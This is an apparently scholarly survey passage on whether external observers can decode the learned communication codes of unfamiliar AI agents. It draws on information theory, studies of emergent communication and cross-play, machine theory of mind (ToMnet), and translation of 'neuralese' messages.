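In the robot-arm experiment, the observer read unseen actors reliably only when it received the energy of each movement. The researchers knew energy mattered because they had included it in the actors' loss. By reducing each movement to this one number, they did the hardest part of the observer's task for it. They acknowledged this and presented it as a way to separate whether the actors shared a structure from whether an observer could discover it. The result is good evidence that the actors shared a structure, but it doesn't show that an observer can find the relevant feature by watching.

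According to Varga's summary, Kapoor and Narayanan count a model's use of features it shouldn't have as a type of leakage. Whether energy is such a feature depends on the purpose. A robot with access to another robot's power meter could use it legitimately, but one with only a camera would have to estimate the energy from what it sees, and its score should include the errors in that estimate.

Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

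- **Other summaries.** Give the observer a different single number, such as the distance the arm travels or its final height. If this works as well as energy, the benefit may come from having a simpler input, or from a feature that happens to vary with energy.
- **Actors without the structure.** Train actors with equally frequent intents, or without the energy loss, and give the observer their energy. Its accuracy should fall to the baseline. Bullard and colleagues trained actors of both kinds, but used only actors with unequal frequencies and the energy loss in the observer test.
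- **A fixed rule.** Rank each actor's movements by energy and assign the lowest to the commonest intent, the next lowest to the second commonest and so on. This rule needs no training actors. If it does as well as the trained observer, watching eight actors has added nothing.
- **Both inputs together.** Give the observer the whole movement and the energy. If its accuracy drops back towards that of the movement-only observer, it is still relying on features that don't carry over.

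The fixed rule would be especially useful because the designers of the actors and of the observer may know the same facts about costs and frequencies. The observer could then read actors it has never seen by reasoning about the task, without experience of other actors.

### Other bodies and other algorithms

All ten actors had the same arm and learned by the same method, and differed only in their random seeds. The unseen actors were therefore only slightly unfamiliar to the observer, whereas an observer in a factory or on a road would meet machines of different sizes from different makers.

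Energy is an example of a feature that may not transfer to a different body. In the formula for the energy loss, doubling the moment of inertia makes the same movement use four times as much energy. Suppose an observer has learned that "yes" takes less than 10 units and "no" takes more. A heavier arm might use 20 units for "yes" and 60 for "no", and the observer would interpret both as "no". "Yes" still takes less energy than "no", but an observer that has learned fixed limits and sees one movement at a time can't use that difference.

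Tests with people show similar problems when the sensor is worn on a different part of the body. *UniMotion* (2026) compares programs that recognise gestures from motion sensors. Two earlier programs, DeepSense and LIMU-BERT, were 67% and 62% accurate on hand gestures by sighted people. On gestures recorded with earbuds, their accuracy fell to 22% and 42%, even though there were only 7 gestures to distinguish instead of 20. The paper's new program was about 85% accurate on both, and on hand gestures by blind people. The datasets also differ in size and gesture length, so the change of device may not explain the whole drop.

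Actors trained with other algorithms need a separate test. In Lucas and Allen's Hanabi experiments, agents' success with partners from other seeds hardly predicted their success with partners from other algorithms, and an observer might depend on its training actors in the same way. If those actors all learned with the same weight on energy, for example, the observer may not recognise the movements of actors that learned with a smaller weight.

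Researchers could check this by holding out whole groups, such as all actors with a longer arm or all actors from one learning method, and reporting a score for each group. Estimated failure rates apply only to the kind of actor tested. If an observer reads 20 unseen seeds of one algorithm without a failure, the 14% limit on its failure rate holds for further seeds of that algorithm, but not for actors trained by other methods.

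## What carries over from known actors to a new one

An observer that has watched thousands of actors may still know nothing specific about the next one, so it has to read the newcomer's first message using only its knowledge of how actors generally behave. This limits how much any observer can read, and the limit depends on how much the actors' codes differ.

### The cost of not knowing the actor

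Let G be the intent, M the message or movement, and A an actor drawn at random from some population. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

To someone who knows this actor's code, the message reveals I(G;M|A) bits about the intent. Someone who knows only how common each code is in the population gets I(G;M) bits. The chain rule of information theory connects the two, because it allows the information that M and A jointly give about G to be split in either order:

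$$I(G;M,A)=I(G;A)+I(G;M\mid A)=I(G;M)+I(G;A\mid M)$$

If intents don't depend on who the actor is, I(G;A) is zero, and rearranging gives

$$I(G;M\mid A)-I(G;M)=I(G;A\mid M)$$

The left side is the information an observer loses because the actor is unfamiliar. The right side is the information the actor's identity would add once the observer has seen the message. The loss is zero only if a message means the same thing whichever actor sends it. More training on other actors can bring an observer closer to I(G;M) but not beyond it, because recordings of those actors don't show which code the new actor uses.

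Suppose actors have to convey "yes" or "no", each equally often. Some raise an arm for "yes" and lower it for "no", while the rest do the opposite. Anyone who knows an actor's code gets one full bit of information from the gesture. How much an observer learns without knowing the code depends on what share of the actors use each code.

| Actors with the commoner code | Bits that remain | Bits lost | Best possible accuracy |
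|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 99% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With a 90/10 split, for example, the remaining information is 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53 bits. The 90% accuracy is an average over actors, because the observer reads every message correctly from nine actors in ten and misreads every message from the tenth.

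Accuracy can also miss information that carries over. Suppose "yes" is the intent two thirds of the time and 60% of actors raise an arm for it. A raised arm makes "yes" 75% likely, and a lowered arm makes it 57% likely. The best guess is "yes" either way, so accuracy stays at the majority-class baseline of 67%, although the movement provides about 0.03 bits of information about the intent.

The limit applies to whatever the observer sees in the test. If the observer sees several messages from the new actor, the earlier ones may reveal the code, and the observer then has some data from that actor.

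People seem to distinguish between what one partner knows and what everyone knows. *From partners to populations* (2021) discusses experiments in which a speaker repeatedly describes the same pictures to one listener. The descriptions become much shorter over time, but speakers return to longer ones when the listener is replaced. The new listener doesn't know the history behind the short labels but can understand longer descriptions because they rely on language that strangers share.

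### Features that mean the same for every actor

An observer can ignore the parts of a message whose meaning varies between actors. If it uses only a feature Φ of the message, it loses nothing with a new actor as long as I(G;A|Φ) = 0. Domain generalisation is a similar problem in machine learning, in which a model trained on data from several sources has to work on a new one.

*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes two approaches. One looks for features that predict the answer but don't identify the source of the data. The other, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in every source.

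An observer needs features that mean the same thing for every actor, which is the condition in invariant risk minimisation. Removing signs of the actor's identity doesn't guarantee this. In the 90/10 example, actors with either code raise and lower their arms equally often, so a single movement doesn't show who made it. A method that only removed signs of identity would therefore keep the movement as a feature, even though its meaning is reversed for one actor in ten.

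A feature computed from a movement can't contain more information about the intent than the movement itself. So when Bullard and colleagues gave their observer only a movement's energy and the observer became more accurate, they had made information already in the movement easier to use.

### Twenty-five codes for four sectors

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured how well separately trained agents could read one another. In their task, a simulated drone can see which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive to it. The vehicle can sense the goal only within 0.7 metres. At every step, the drone sends the vehicle one of four symbols (two bits).

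One study trained 25 drone-vehicle pairs with different seeds and tested all 600 combinations of a drone and a vehicle from different runs. Vehicles reached the goal in 98.0% of episodes with the drone they had trained with, but in only 14.4% with a drone from another run. Messages from an unfamiliar drone were therefore worse than no messages, since a scripted vehicle that received none and drove to one sector succeeded 24.2% of the time.

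The researchers also fitted a decoder for each seed, which guesses the sector from the symbol, and applied it to the other seeds.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decoder on its own seed | 0.535 |
| Always guessing the commonest sector | 0.445 |
| Decoder on another seed, after the best relabelling | 0.416 |
| Decoder on another seed, without relabelling | 0.271 |

The baseline is probably higher than 0.25 because long episodes contribute more steps to the data, even though all four sectors are equally likely at the start of an episode.

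Even on its own seed, a decoder beat the baseline by only nine percentage points, although the vehicle almost always found the goal. One reason is that the drone's symbols mix place names with steering commands. In a separate analysis, knowing the symbol improved guesses about the sector by 17.6 points and guesses about which way the vehicle had to steer by 16.7. The paper doesn't explain why the sector figure is higher in this analysis. The mixture works well for the vehicle, which gets a new symbol at every step and can correct its course, but it gives an observer only part of the information needed to name the sector.

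Each decoder had also learned from just one actor. An observer trained on 24 drones could notice that their symbols conflict and guess the most common sector instead, which would raise its accuracy from 0.271 to about 0.445. The low score shows how badly a decoder trained on one drone's code reads another's, not the best an observer trained on many drones could do.

### Relabelling one code into another

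If two codes use different symbols for the same things, swapping symbols should make them compatible. Chauhan and Bera searched for the best permutation of symbols for every pair of seeds, using steps from both runs. They tried one permutation for the whole episode and a separate one for each of four contexts. The table shows how much of the gap between self-play and cross-play each method closed.

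| Relabelling | Share of the gap closed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One permutation throughout | 17.3% | 12.6–22.6% |
| One permutation per context | 14.7% | 10.2–19.6% |
| Shuffled control | 8.6% | 3.9–13.7% |

The gap is 83.6 percentage points, and the best method would raise success with unfamiliar partners from about 14% to 29%. The confidence interval for the share of the gap it closes extends up to 22.6%, so the researchers conclude that at least 77% remains.

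The shuffled control destroys any real correspondence between the codes before the relabelling, so it should close none of the gap if success depends only on matching meanings. It closed 8.6%, partly because a relabelling can replace symbols the vehicle rarely encountered in training with ones it encountered more often. About half of the 17.3% closed by the unshuffled relabelling may therefore have nothing to do with shared meaning, so that figure alone is not clear evidence of a common code.

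Relabelling requires data from the new actor, so 0.416 is not a zero-shot score. Even with this help, the decoders remained below the baseline. If the codes had differed only in their labels, relabelling would have brought accuracy back to about 0.535. Accuracy stayed lower, so the drones must also differ in which situations they group under one symbol.

Marincat (2026), in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, found a related pattern in chains of small language models. In each chain, four copies of a model work through a calculation in turn, and each sends the next a message, a list of numbers that represents a running value from 0 to 16. Messages with the same value were almost always interchangeable within a chain. Marincat then transplanted messages between six separately trained chains.

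Two of the chains that started from the same random values but received their training data in a different order used each other's messages with perfect accuracy. Another such pair was partly compatible, with accuracy of at least 75% in every test condition. Among chains with different starting values, a transplanted message produced the right result 4% of the time on average, compared with 6% for guessing.

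Marincat tried to translate between the incompatible chains by fitting a map on nine of the 17 values and testing it on the other eight. A rotation of the message raised average accuracy to 36%. More flexible maps did worse, with 20% for a linear map and 10% for a small neural network. For the nine values used in fitting, the rotation was almost perfect even at new positions in the chain. Examples of some values therefore didn't reveal how the other chain represented the rest.

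Changing the seed usually changes both the starting values and the order of the training data. Marincat's results suggest that the starting values matter more, although only two pairs had the same start. Actors adapted from one common network may therefore be easier to read than actors with separate starts.

### When the best codes differ only in labels

Chauhan and Bera also proved an identifiability theorem, which gives conditions under which all optimal codes are the same apart from their labels. What matters for the return is how a code groups situations, meaning which ones get the same symbol. The theorem assumes finitely many states and messages, bounded rewards, a limited number of steps and a setting that both agents know. It also has three more demanding conditions:

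- The channel must be too narrow for the agents to do as well as they could with unlimited messages. Otherwise, different codes could use the spare capacity in different ways.
- The tasks must be varied enough that merging two groups of an optimal code would lower the return by a definite amount.
- No two different groupings may earn exactly the same return, and a strict rule must settle any remaining ties.

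Under these conditions, every optimal code is deterministic, meaning it always uses the same symbol in the same situation. There are finitely many ways to group the situations, and no two yield the same return, so one grouping is best. Two codes with this grouping can differ only in which symbol they use for each group.

In a task with several steps, what these symbols mean can also change with the context, which is whatever both agents currently know. A drone could use symbol 1 for "north" during the first second and for "south" afterwards, and a vehicle that switched at the same time would perform just as well. The theorem therefore allows a different relabelling in each context. A one-step referential game has only one context, so a single permutation is enough.

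The condition about ties is essential. Chauhan and Bera calculated every optimal code in a small example. With two or four symbols, the codes differed only in their labels, but with three there were two incompatible groupings, even though the channel was still too narrow. Four goals at the corners of a square would create a similar tie. An actor with three symbols has to use one of them for two corners, and merging the northern corners is as good as merging the southern ones.

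The drone task could not test the theorem properly. Episodes end when the vehicle finds the goal, so the four contexts averaged 1,270.5, 484.5, 8.8 and 1.6 matched steps per pair of runs. Four symbols can be permuted in 24 ways, and two steps are far too few to choose among them. The permutations for the later contexts therefore mostly fitted noise, which probably explains why a separate permutation for each context closed less of the gap than a single one throughout. Chauhan and Bera say that a fair test would need contexts that occur about equally often.

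The task also doesn't seem to meet the theorem's conditions. A hand-written code with the same four symbols succeeded in 99.9% of episodes, compared with 100% for an unlimited channel, so two bits were nearly always enough. The four sectors are also arranged symmetrically, which makes ties more likely.

Even if the conditions held, the theorem wouldn't allow an observer to read a new actor immediately. If all relabellings are equally likely, I(G;M) is zero and the observer can only guess. Chauhan and Bera write that identifiability would make zero-shot cooperation possible, but something else would have to determine the labels, such as each message using a different amount of energy. Identifiability would make the learning problem much smaller, because the observer would have to learn only the new actor's labels and not a whole new code.

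### Partners and observers can fail separately

An actor may be understandable to a new partner, to an external observer, to both or to neither. Each combination is possible.

| | Observer reads unseen actors | Observer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New partners succeed** | Every intent has its own cost level; sketches resemble what they depict | The code depends on something only the agents can sense |
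| **New partners fail** | Actors share a feature that their partners didn't learn to use | Free symbols with arbitrary meanings |

A new partner and an outside observer both fail in the referential game with free symbols, because neither can learn anything from a single message sent by an unfamiliar agent. The drones are probably a real example, although nobody has tested them with an observer trained on many seeds.

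Coordinating with a new actor and reading one from the outside can both succeed when actors share a code. In *Drawing with Strangers*, strangers understood agents only 22.9% of the time if the agents had trained alone, interpreting their own sketches, but about 90% of the time if they had trained in groups of 256. Sketches from different groups were more alike when the groups were larger, and closer to reference sketches that a program had optimised only to resemble the picture. Agents whose sketches were closer to these references communicated better with strangers.

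Understanding between groups improved much more slowly when only one side varied, with many actors training with one receiver or one actor with many receivers. Colour photographs were also harder than handwritten digits. With groups of 64, agents from different groups understood each other 46% of the time, compared with 60% for agents in the same group.

*Drawing with Strangers* didn't test an external observer, but an observer that sees what a successful receiver sees could do equally well by copying the receiver's method. The same is true of any game in which a player's action is a guess at its partner's intent. If new partners succeed in such a game and no observer can, the partners must have information that the observer lacks.

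### Partners that fail while an observer succeeds

Suppose each actor expresses its intent through the energy and direction of a movement. All actors share the same code for energy, but each has its own code for direction. A receiver that trains with one actor may learn to rely on direction and fail with other actors. Training on many actors encourages an observer to learn the energy code and ignore direction, because the meaning of direction changes from actor to actor. The robot arms of Bullard and colleagues were a partial example, since their receivers couldn't read other actors but an observer that was given the energy could.

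In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained networks to infer the hidden cards in a Hanabi player's hand from everything that player had seen, without giving the networks the key feature. They used thirteen agents trained with SAD. These agents averaged only 6.26 out of 25 when they played with one another. Some networks learned from games by six or twelve of the agents, and others from games by one.

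The networks trained on several agents were tested on games by an agent left out of their training, and they predicted the cards almost as well as a network trained on that agent's own games. The team concludes that the networks had learned to interpret what agents communicate by convention. But the networks had an easier task than an external observer, because they saw the game from a player's seat, including the partner's cards, and saw all the earlier moves, which may reveal an agent's conventions.

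Reading unfamiliar agents well helped only a little in playing with them. Muglich and colleagues trained a new agent to play with six of the SAD agents and tested it with the other seven. It scored 10.29 on its own and 12.36 when it also received the internal state of the card-predicting network. The same addition raised the score with Other-Play agents from 17.49 to 18.30. An agent that understands a hint still has to choose moves that its partner will understand, and the network had learned only to predict cards.

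### Partners that succeed while an observer fails

An observer can also fail to understand two partners because it lacks information they share. Suppose two robots communicate by leaning left or right, and leaning into the wind takes more energy. The wind comes from either side equally often. One robot, the actor, conveys "yes" two thirds of the time and "no" the rest.

The best code is to lean with the wind for "yes" and into it for "no". Every training run that finds the optimum learns this code, so robots from different runs understand each other perfectly. An observer whose camera can't detect the wind sees robots lean left and right equally often for both intents. The observer's best strategy is to always guess "yes", which is right 67% of the time.

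Neither experience with more actors nor knowledge of the actor's code would help this observer. If M is only what the camera sees, I(G;M|A) and I(G;M) are both zero here, so the observer loses no information by not knowing the actor. It needs a wind gauge, which would let it read every robot that uses the best code.

The missing information may also come through physical contact. In another task by Chauhan and Bera, two simulated humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, and only one knows where it should go. They succeeded 99.9% of the time without sending any messages, because the second humanoid could feel its partner's direction through the box. An observer that monitored only messages would have had no data on how they coordinated. The researchers didn't test partners that hadn't trained together in this task, so the result doesn't show zero-shot coordination.

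### Coordination without shared meanings

Two agents can also coordinate perfectly without using signals in the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which agents take turns as actor and receiver. The actor sees a red or green light in one room and sends a signal. The receiver, in another room, opens or closes a switch. Neither knows in advance which action goes with which light. Both then learn whether the action was right, but the actor never sees the action itself.

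Suppose red requires an open switch and green a closed one. When Alice sees red, she sends "ba", and Bob has learned to open the switch when he hears it. When Bob sees green, he also sends "ba", and Alice has learned to close the switch. Both directions work every time, although "ba" means red when Alice says it and green when Bob does. If Alice saw red and then heard her own signal, she would close the switch when it should be open.

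In 1,000 runs with two agents, the average reward reached the maximum of 1.00. But the receiver responded to the signal as the actor itself would have in only 49% of episodes. The two responses always matched in about 40% of runs and never matched in another 40%, and the reward was the same in both cases.

When a third agent joined, the average reward was still only 0.80 after 10,000 further episodes. Pairs that shared meanings recovered. Pairs whose two agents used opposite meanings did not, because the newcomer would have had to interpret "ba" differently depending on who sent it, and these agents didn't keep track of the sender.

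When three agents trained together from the start and all interacted with one another, they almost always developed shared meanings. Each agent has a single way of interpreting signals, so the other two must signal in the same way for it to understand them both. Since this is true for each of the three, they must all use one code. Kondylidis and colleagues found that three or even four agents were not enough to ensure a shared code if they formed two groups and interacted only with members of the other group, because each group could then send signals in its own code.

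An observer that watched Alice and Bob without knowing who was speaking would see "ba" stand for red and green equally often and learn nothing from it. If it knew who was speaking, it could decode every signal. This is the 50/50 case from the two-code example, but here a single successful pair uses both codes.

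## Observers that learn a new actor's code from its behaviour

An observer can overcome the limit on reading a new actor's first message by watching the actor for a while. It then uses some of the actor's behaviour to decode the rest, which machine-learning researchers call few-shot learning. The test is no longer zero-shot, and its score measures how quickly the observer learns a new code.

Let H be everything the observer has already seen this actor do. If intents don't depend on the actor or on earlier rounds, the information in the next message satisfies

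$$I(G;M)\;\le\;I(G;M\mid H)\;\le\;I(G;M\mid A)$$

An observer that at first knows only the population of actors can learn a new actor's code by watching it act. How much of the code it learns depends on what it sees.

Take a referential game with ten equally common intents, ten free symbols and a random one-to-one code. Suppose the observer learns the true intent after every message and remembers the pair.

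| Messages seen from this actor, with their intents | Expected accuracy on the next message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 96% |

Experience with other actors can help here only by teaching the observer that codes are one-to-one, so an unfamiliar symbol can't stand for an intent that already has a symbol.

If nobody reveals the intents, the observer learns nothing from watching this actor, because all the symbols look alike and come up equally often. If the frequencies are unequal, as with the five intents of Bullard and colleagues, an observer could do what codebreakers do and match the most common symbol to the most common intent, and so on down the list. About 50 messages are enough to separate the two most common intents by two standard errors. The two rarest differ in frequency by only two percentage points, so separating them takes about 1,600 messages.

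### A general model and a model of one agent

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer that keeps knowledge about agents in general apart from knowledge about one agent. Their network, ToMnet, watches simulated agents move around small grids with walls and coloured objects. The agents pursue their own rewards and aren't trying to convey anything, so ToMnet reads goals from ordinary behaviour instead of decoding messages. It has three parts:

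1. **Character net.** This network turns each past episode τⱼ of an agent into a list of numbers and adds up the lists: $e_{\text{char}}=\sum_j f(\tau_j)$.
2. **Mental-state net.** This network summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, given its character.
3. **Prediction net.** This network combines both summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

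All three parts train together on many agents, so their weights encode what the agents have in common. When a new agent appears, the weights stay fixed and only the summaries change.

The simplest experiment shows why the general part matters. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities. Its parameter α is low if most agents favour a single action. After N observations, of which nₐ were action a, the best estimate of the probability of a is

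$$\frac{n_a+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}$$

Suppose the observer has seen a new agent act once, and it moved left. If α is 0.01, the agent will move left again with probability 1.01/1.05, or about 96%. If α is 3, the probability is 4/16, or 25%, which is only slightly higher than the 20% for an agent the observer has never seen. ToMnet learned to approximate this calculation from 1,000 training agents, without being given the formula.

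ToMnet did worse when the test agents came from a population with a different α from the training agents, because it made the wrong inferences from the same evidence. A version trained on a mixture of predictable and erratic agents learned to infer which kind it was observing.

In another experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects, but a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for moving that they generally took whatever was nearest. If an agent had once walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere on a new grid. The long walk suggested a preference for orange because an agent with a heavy movement penalty would probably have taken something closer. If the agent had instead taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something close.

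### Held-out agents and false beliefs

The researchers then used agents trained by reinforcement learning. One kind was blind, another saw a window of five by five squares but had no memory, and the third had both sight and memory. With four possible favourite objects and ten seeds for each combination of kind and object, there were 120 training agents. Another 120 agents from ten new seeds formed the test set, so no agent appeared in both sets.

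ToMnet used a few past episodes to infer what kind of agent it was watching and predict its movements. It also detected a difference that the researchers hadn't designed or known about. Some agents without memory explored by following the wall on their right, while others followed the wall on their left. An observer has to see an agent move to tell which wall it follows. ToMnet couldn't infer which object blind agents preferred, because they couldn't act on their preferences.

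Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to check whether children understand that others can be wrong. Sally puts something away, someone moves it while she is out, and the child has to say where she will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a grid version in which an agent had to reach a star before collecting its favourite object. When the agent stepped on the star, the other objects sometimes changed places. An agent with a five-by-five view saw this only if it happened within two squares of it.

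The team trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others, with four past episodes of each. If the agent saw its favourite object move, it became much less likely to go back to the old location. If the object moved out of sight, the agent went back as before. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though its input covered the whole grid, including changes the agent had missed. Its predictions were less sharp than the agents' behaviour because it predicted that distant changes would have some effect.

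ToMnet made much the same predictions even when no objects had changed places during its training. Rabinowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that an understanding of false beliefs can arise from watching competent agents. A simpler rule, that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next step, would also explain much of the result. The team later trained ToMnet to predict agents' beliefs directly, but this required the agents to report where they thought each object was, and observers in the real world seldom get such reports.

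### Actors that decide differently

*Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2022) proposed a way around the missing reports. A robot has access to its own beliefs and goals while it acts, so it can use its own behaviour as training data and then apply what it has learned to others. In a simulated test, the observer saw up to five past steps of an agent searching a grid and had to pick the agent's target from four identical objects, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

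The researchers also tested the observer on agents that planned less before each move. The original agents simulated up to 250 possible futures per move, while the new ones simulated as few as 25, which made some searches four times as long. Only one of the observer's two versions had also learned to predict what an agent believes about the target's location. The table shows how often each version picked the right target after training on 25 or 120 maps.

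| Futures the agent simulates | 25 maps, with beliefs | 25 maps, without | 120 maps, with beliefs | 120 maps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (as in training) | 69.5% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| 150 | 68.6% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| 50 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| 25 | 65.8% | 65.0% | 68.5% | 68.6% |

The observer lost only about two to four percentage points with the least capable agents. But these agents used the same planner with less computation, which is a milder change than a different learning method or a person. Bianco and Ognibene conclude that the benefit of learning about beliefs also carries over to the altered agents. It does with 25 maps, though the benefit is smaller, but with 120 maps it is not statistically significant for any of the three.

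Research on such observers long had no agreed definition of its goal. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines it as learning a mapping f from classes of agents to models:

$$f_\tau:\;2^{\mathcal{A}}\to\mathcal{M}\qquad\qquad m=f_\tau(A):\;\mathcal{E}\to\mathcal{O}$$

𝒜 is the set of all agents, and A is a class of one or more of them. The model m for this class takes a description of the agent's surroundings, including their history, and returns "insights" such as the agent's intention, next decision or emotional state. The subscript τ means that the observer keeps revising f.

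ToMnet fits this outline because it produces a model of each agent it observes, but it doesn't meet several of the eight principles that accompany the definition. Its weights stay fixed after training, whereas Cuzzolin wants an observer to learn throughout its life. It also only watches, whereas the principles require an observer to interact with its surroundings and look for evidence that settles ambiguities. If some actors raise an arm for "yes" and others lower it, an active observer could learn an actor's code from a single gesture by asking a question whose answer it already knows. Another principle, that an observer should model strangers on itself until it learns more about them, matches Bianco and Ognibene's approach.

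The definition sets no standard of accuracy and no limit on how much the observer may watch. It describes what an observer should produce, but gives no way to decide which of two observers is better.

### Matching messages by the beliefs they cause

ToMnet learns from how agents move, but an observer of a learned code has to work out what arbitrary messages mean. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) treated this as a translation problem. Its agents exchanged lists of 64 numbers, called "neuralese", and the aim was to find an English phrase for each message. There was no dictionary or bilingual speaker, but people had played the same games in English. The paper treated a message and a phrase as having the same meaning if they led a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation.

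For a listener that observes x_b and receives a message z, this belief is the probability of each situation x_a the speaker might be in:

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)$$

The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is the average divergence between the two beliefs, with most weight on situations where both are likely:

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\beta(z,x_b)\,\big\|\,\beta(z',x_b)\big)\;\middle|\;z,z'\right]$$

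The program chooses the phrase with the smallest mismatch, which may not be the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent sends z. Suppose a car can approach a junction from four directions, all equally likely, and an agent sends z only when it comes from the north. People coming from the north say "okay" 60% of the time and "north" 40% of the time, and everyone else always says "okay". Choosing the most frequent phrase would translate z as "okay", but a listener who hears "okay" would think there was only a one in six chance (0.6/3.6) that the car came from the north. The program chooses "north", which produces exactly the right belief.

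Andreas and colleagues also considered matching messages by the actions they lead to. In one of their examples, one language has a word for every shape, and another has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. "Many" is the most accurate translation of "hexagon", but "few" makes this listener pull the correct lever. A partner in the game would want "few", but an external observer would want the accurate translation. The team chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents.

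This choice of translation provably limits how much reward a partner can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most D, a listener that acts rationally on the translation loses at most √(2D) in reward compared with one that shares the speaker's language. For D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. At D = 0.5, the limit reaches 1, which is the full range of rewards, so it no longer guarantees anything.

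In games about colours and photographs of birds, belief matching beat both random phrases and the obvious method. It did much worse in a driving game in which two cars that couldn't see each other had to avoid a collision. The listener had to tell from one message which of two situations the speaker was in.

| Translation | Agent's message, simulated human listener | Human's message, agent as listener |
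|---|---|---|
| Random phrase or message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most frequent in the same situations | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Belief matching | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| None needed, same language | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A score of 0.57 is only a little better than a coin toss. The simulated listener agreed with real people's choices 77% of the time in this game, so the score for human readers is approximate.

The method requires an estimate of how likely the new actor is to send each message in each situation. Andreas and colleagues learned this from the agent's own play, with full access to what it observed. The method also requires human players with a comparable strategy. If only a few people describe the junction as the agent does, the method can still find their phrases, but if nobody does, it returns the least bad match.

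*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a way to read codes whose messages contain several symbols. The program groups an actor's messages by a known property of the picture, such as its shape, and looks for positions where the symbol never changes within a group. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in every message. If all messages about circles have the same third symbol and other messages don't, that symbol probably means "circle". This method, too, requires labelled messages from the actor being read. A single stray message can hide a pattern, so the researchers first removed rare messages from one of their datasets.

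### Learning a community's language from recordings

An observer that has learned a code could also use it to join the actors. In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) argue that zero-shot coordination is often unnecessarily hard because it rules out existing conventions. For example, if someone is injured in a London street, passers-by can organise help immediately because they share a language. In their cooperative language acquisition problem, a new agent studies recordings of a community and then replaces one of its members. It can't practise with the community, so it has to succeed at the first meeting.

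Each recording contains four items: what the speaker observed, its message, what the listener observed and what the listener did. The simplest approach is imitation, in which the newcomer learns to send the messages and take the actions in the recordings. The alternative is translation:

1. Train a separate community from scratch on the same task. It develops its own code.
2. For each recorded message, compute what a member of this new community would have said in the speaker's place.
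3. Train one network to translate the old community's messages into the new code, and another to translate in the opposite direction.
4. Let the newcomer play with the skills it already has and translate everything it hears and says.

The translation may depend on what the newcomer observes, so unlike a single relabelling of one seed's symbols into another's, it can handle symbols whose meaning changes with context.

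When trained on recordings of 100 episodes of a simple grid game, both the translator and the imitator did as well as the original member. When the recordings were limited to episodes in which that member was in the first two columns of the grid, the translator still did well, but the imitator did significantly worse because it had no examples of what to do elsewhere.

In a driving game, the translator did better with few recordings, but the imitator overtook it as the number grew. This changed when the researchers added a pit. Experienced drivers avoided it, so the recordings contained little about how to behave near it, and the imitator did much worse even with 1,000 episodes.

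The team also recorded a person steering both cars for 70 episodes, and treated each steering command as a message from the other car. When the researchers played with the resulting agents, only the translator's messages helped them reach the goal sooner than random messages did. This is encouraging but weak evidence about human language, because the messages were limited to three steering commands and the players were the researchers themselves.

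### When the observer can't see the intent

All the recordings in that study include what the speaker saw. An observer on a street corner usually lacks this information. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, ask what such an observer can learn from only the messages and the listener's actions. In a referential game, the messages are easy to decode if the observer can see the listener's guess. A listener that has trained with the speaker is nearly always right, so the observer can use its guess as a label for the message.

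In the task, the actor knows which square on a grid is the goal, and the listener has to walk there. The observer sees neither the goal nor the listener's starting square. It knows the rules and assumes that both agents are rational, so it expects the listener never to waste a step.

Suppose the grid is four by four, and after the message 0011 the listener moves right, right and up. It must have started in one of the two leftmost columns and below the top row, or it would have run into a wall. So the goal must be in one of the two rightmost columns and the top three rows, which leaves 6 of the 16 squares.

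Suppose 0011 comes up again and the listener moves left, then down twice. By the same reasoning, the goal is in the first three columns and the bottom two rows. Only the square in the third column and the third row from the top fits both episodes, so the observer has learned what 0011 means without ever seeing the goal.

This works only if the observer considers the right kind of strategy. Many strategies may be optimal, and Cope and McBurney distinguish two ways in which they can be equivalent:

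- **Environment-level equivalence.** Two pairs of agents take the same physical actions in every situation, whatever they say. A pair that always moves sideways first is not equivalent to one that always moves up or down first, although both arrive equally fast.
- **Communication-level equivalence.** Two pairs act alike, and a one-to-one relabelling φ also turns one pair's messages into the other's, so that $\pi_A^c(o)=\phi(\pi_B^c(o))$ for every observation o. An actor with a separate message for each of 25 squares is not equivalent to one that only says "up", "down", "left" or "right", because no relabelling can turn 4 messages into 25.

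An observer that expects listeners to move sideways first could not explain one that goes up and then right. An observer that considers every optimal strategy would avoid this error, but there may be too many strategies to check.

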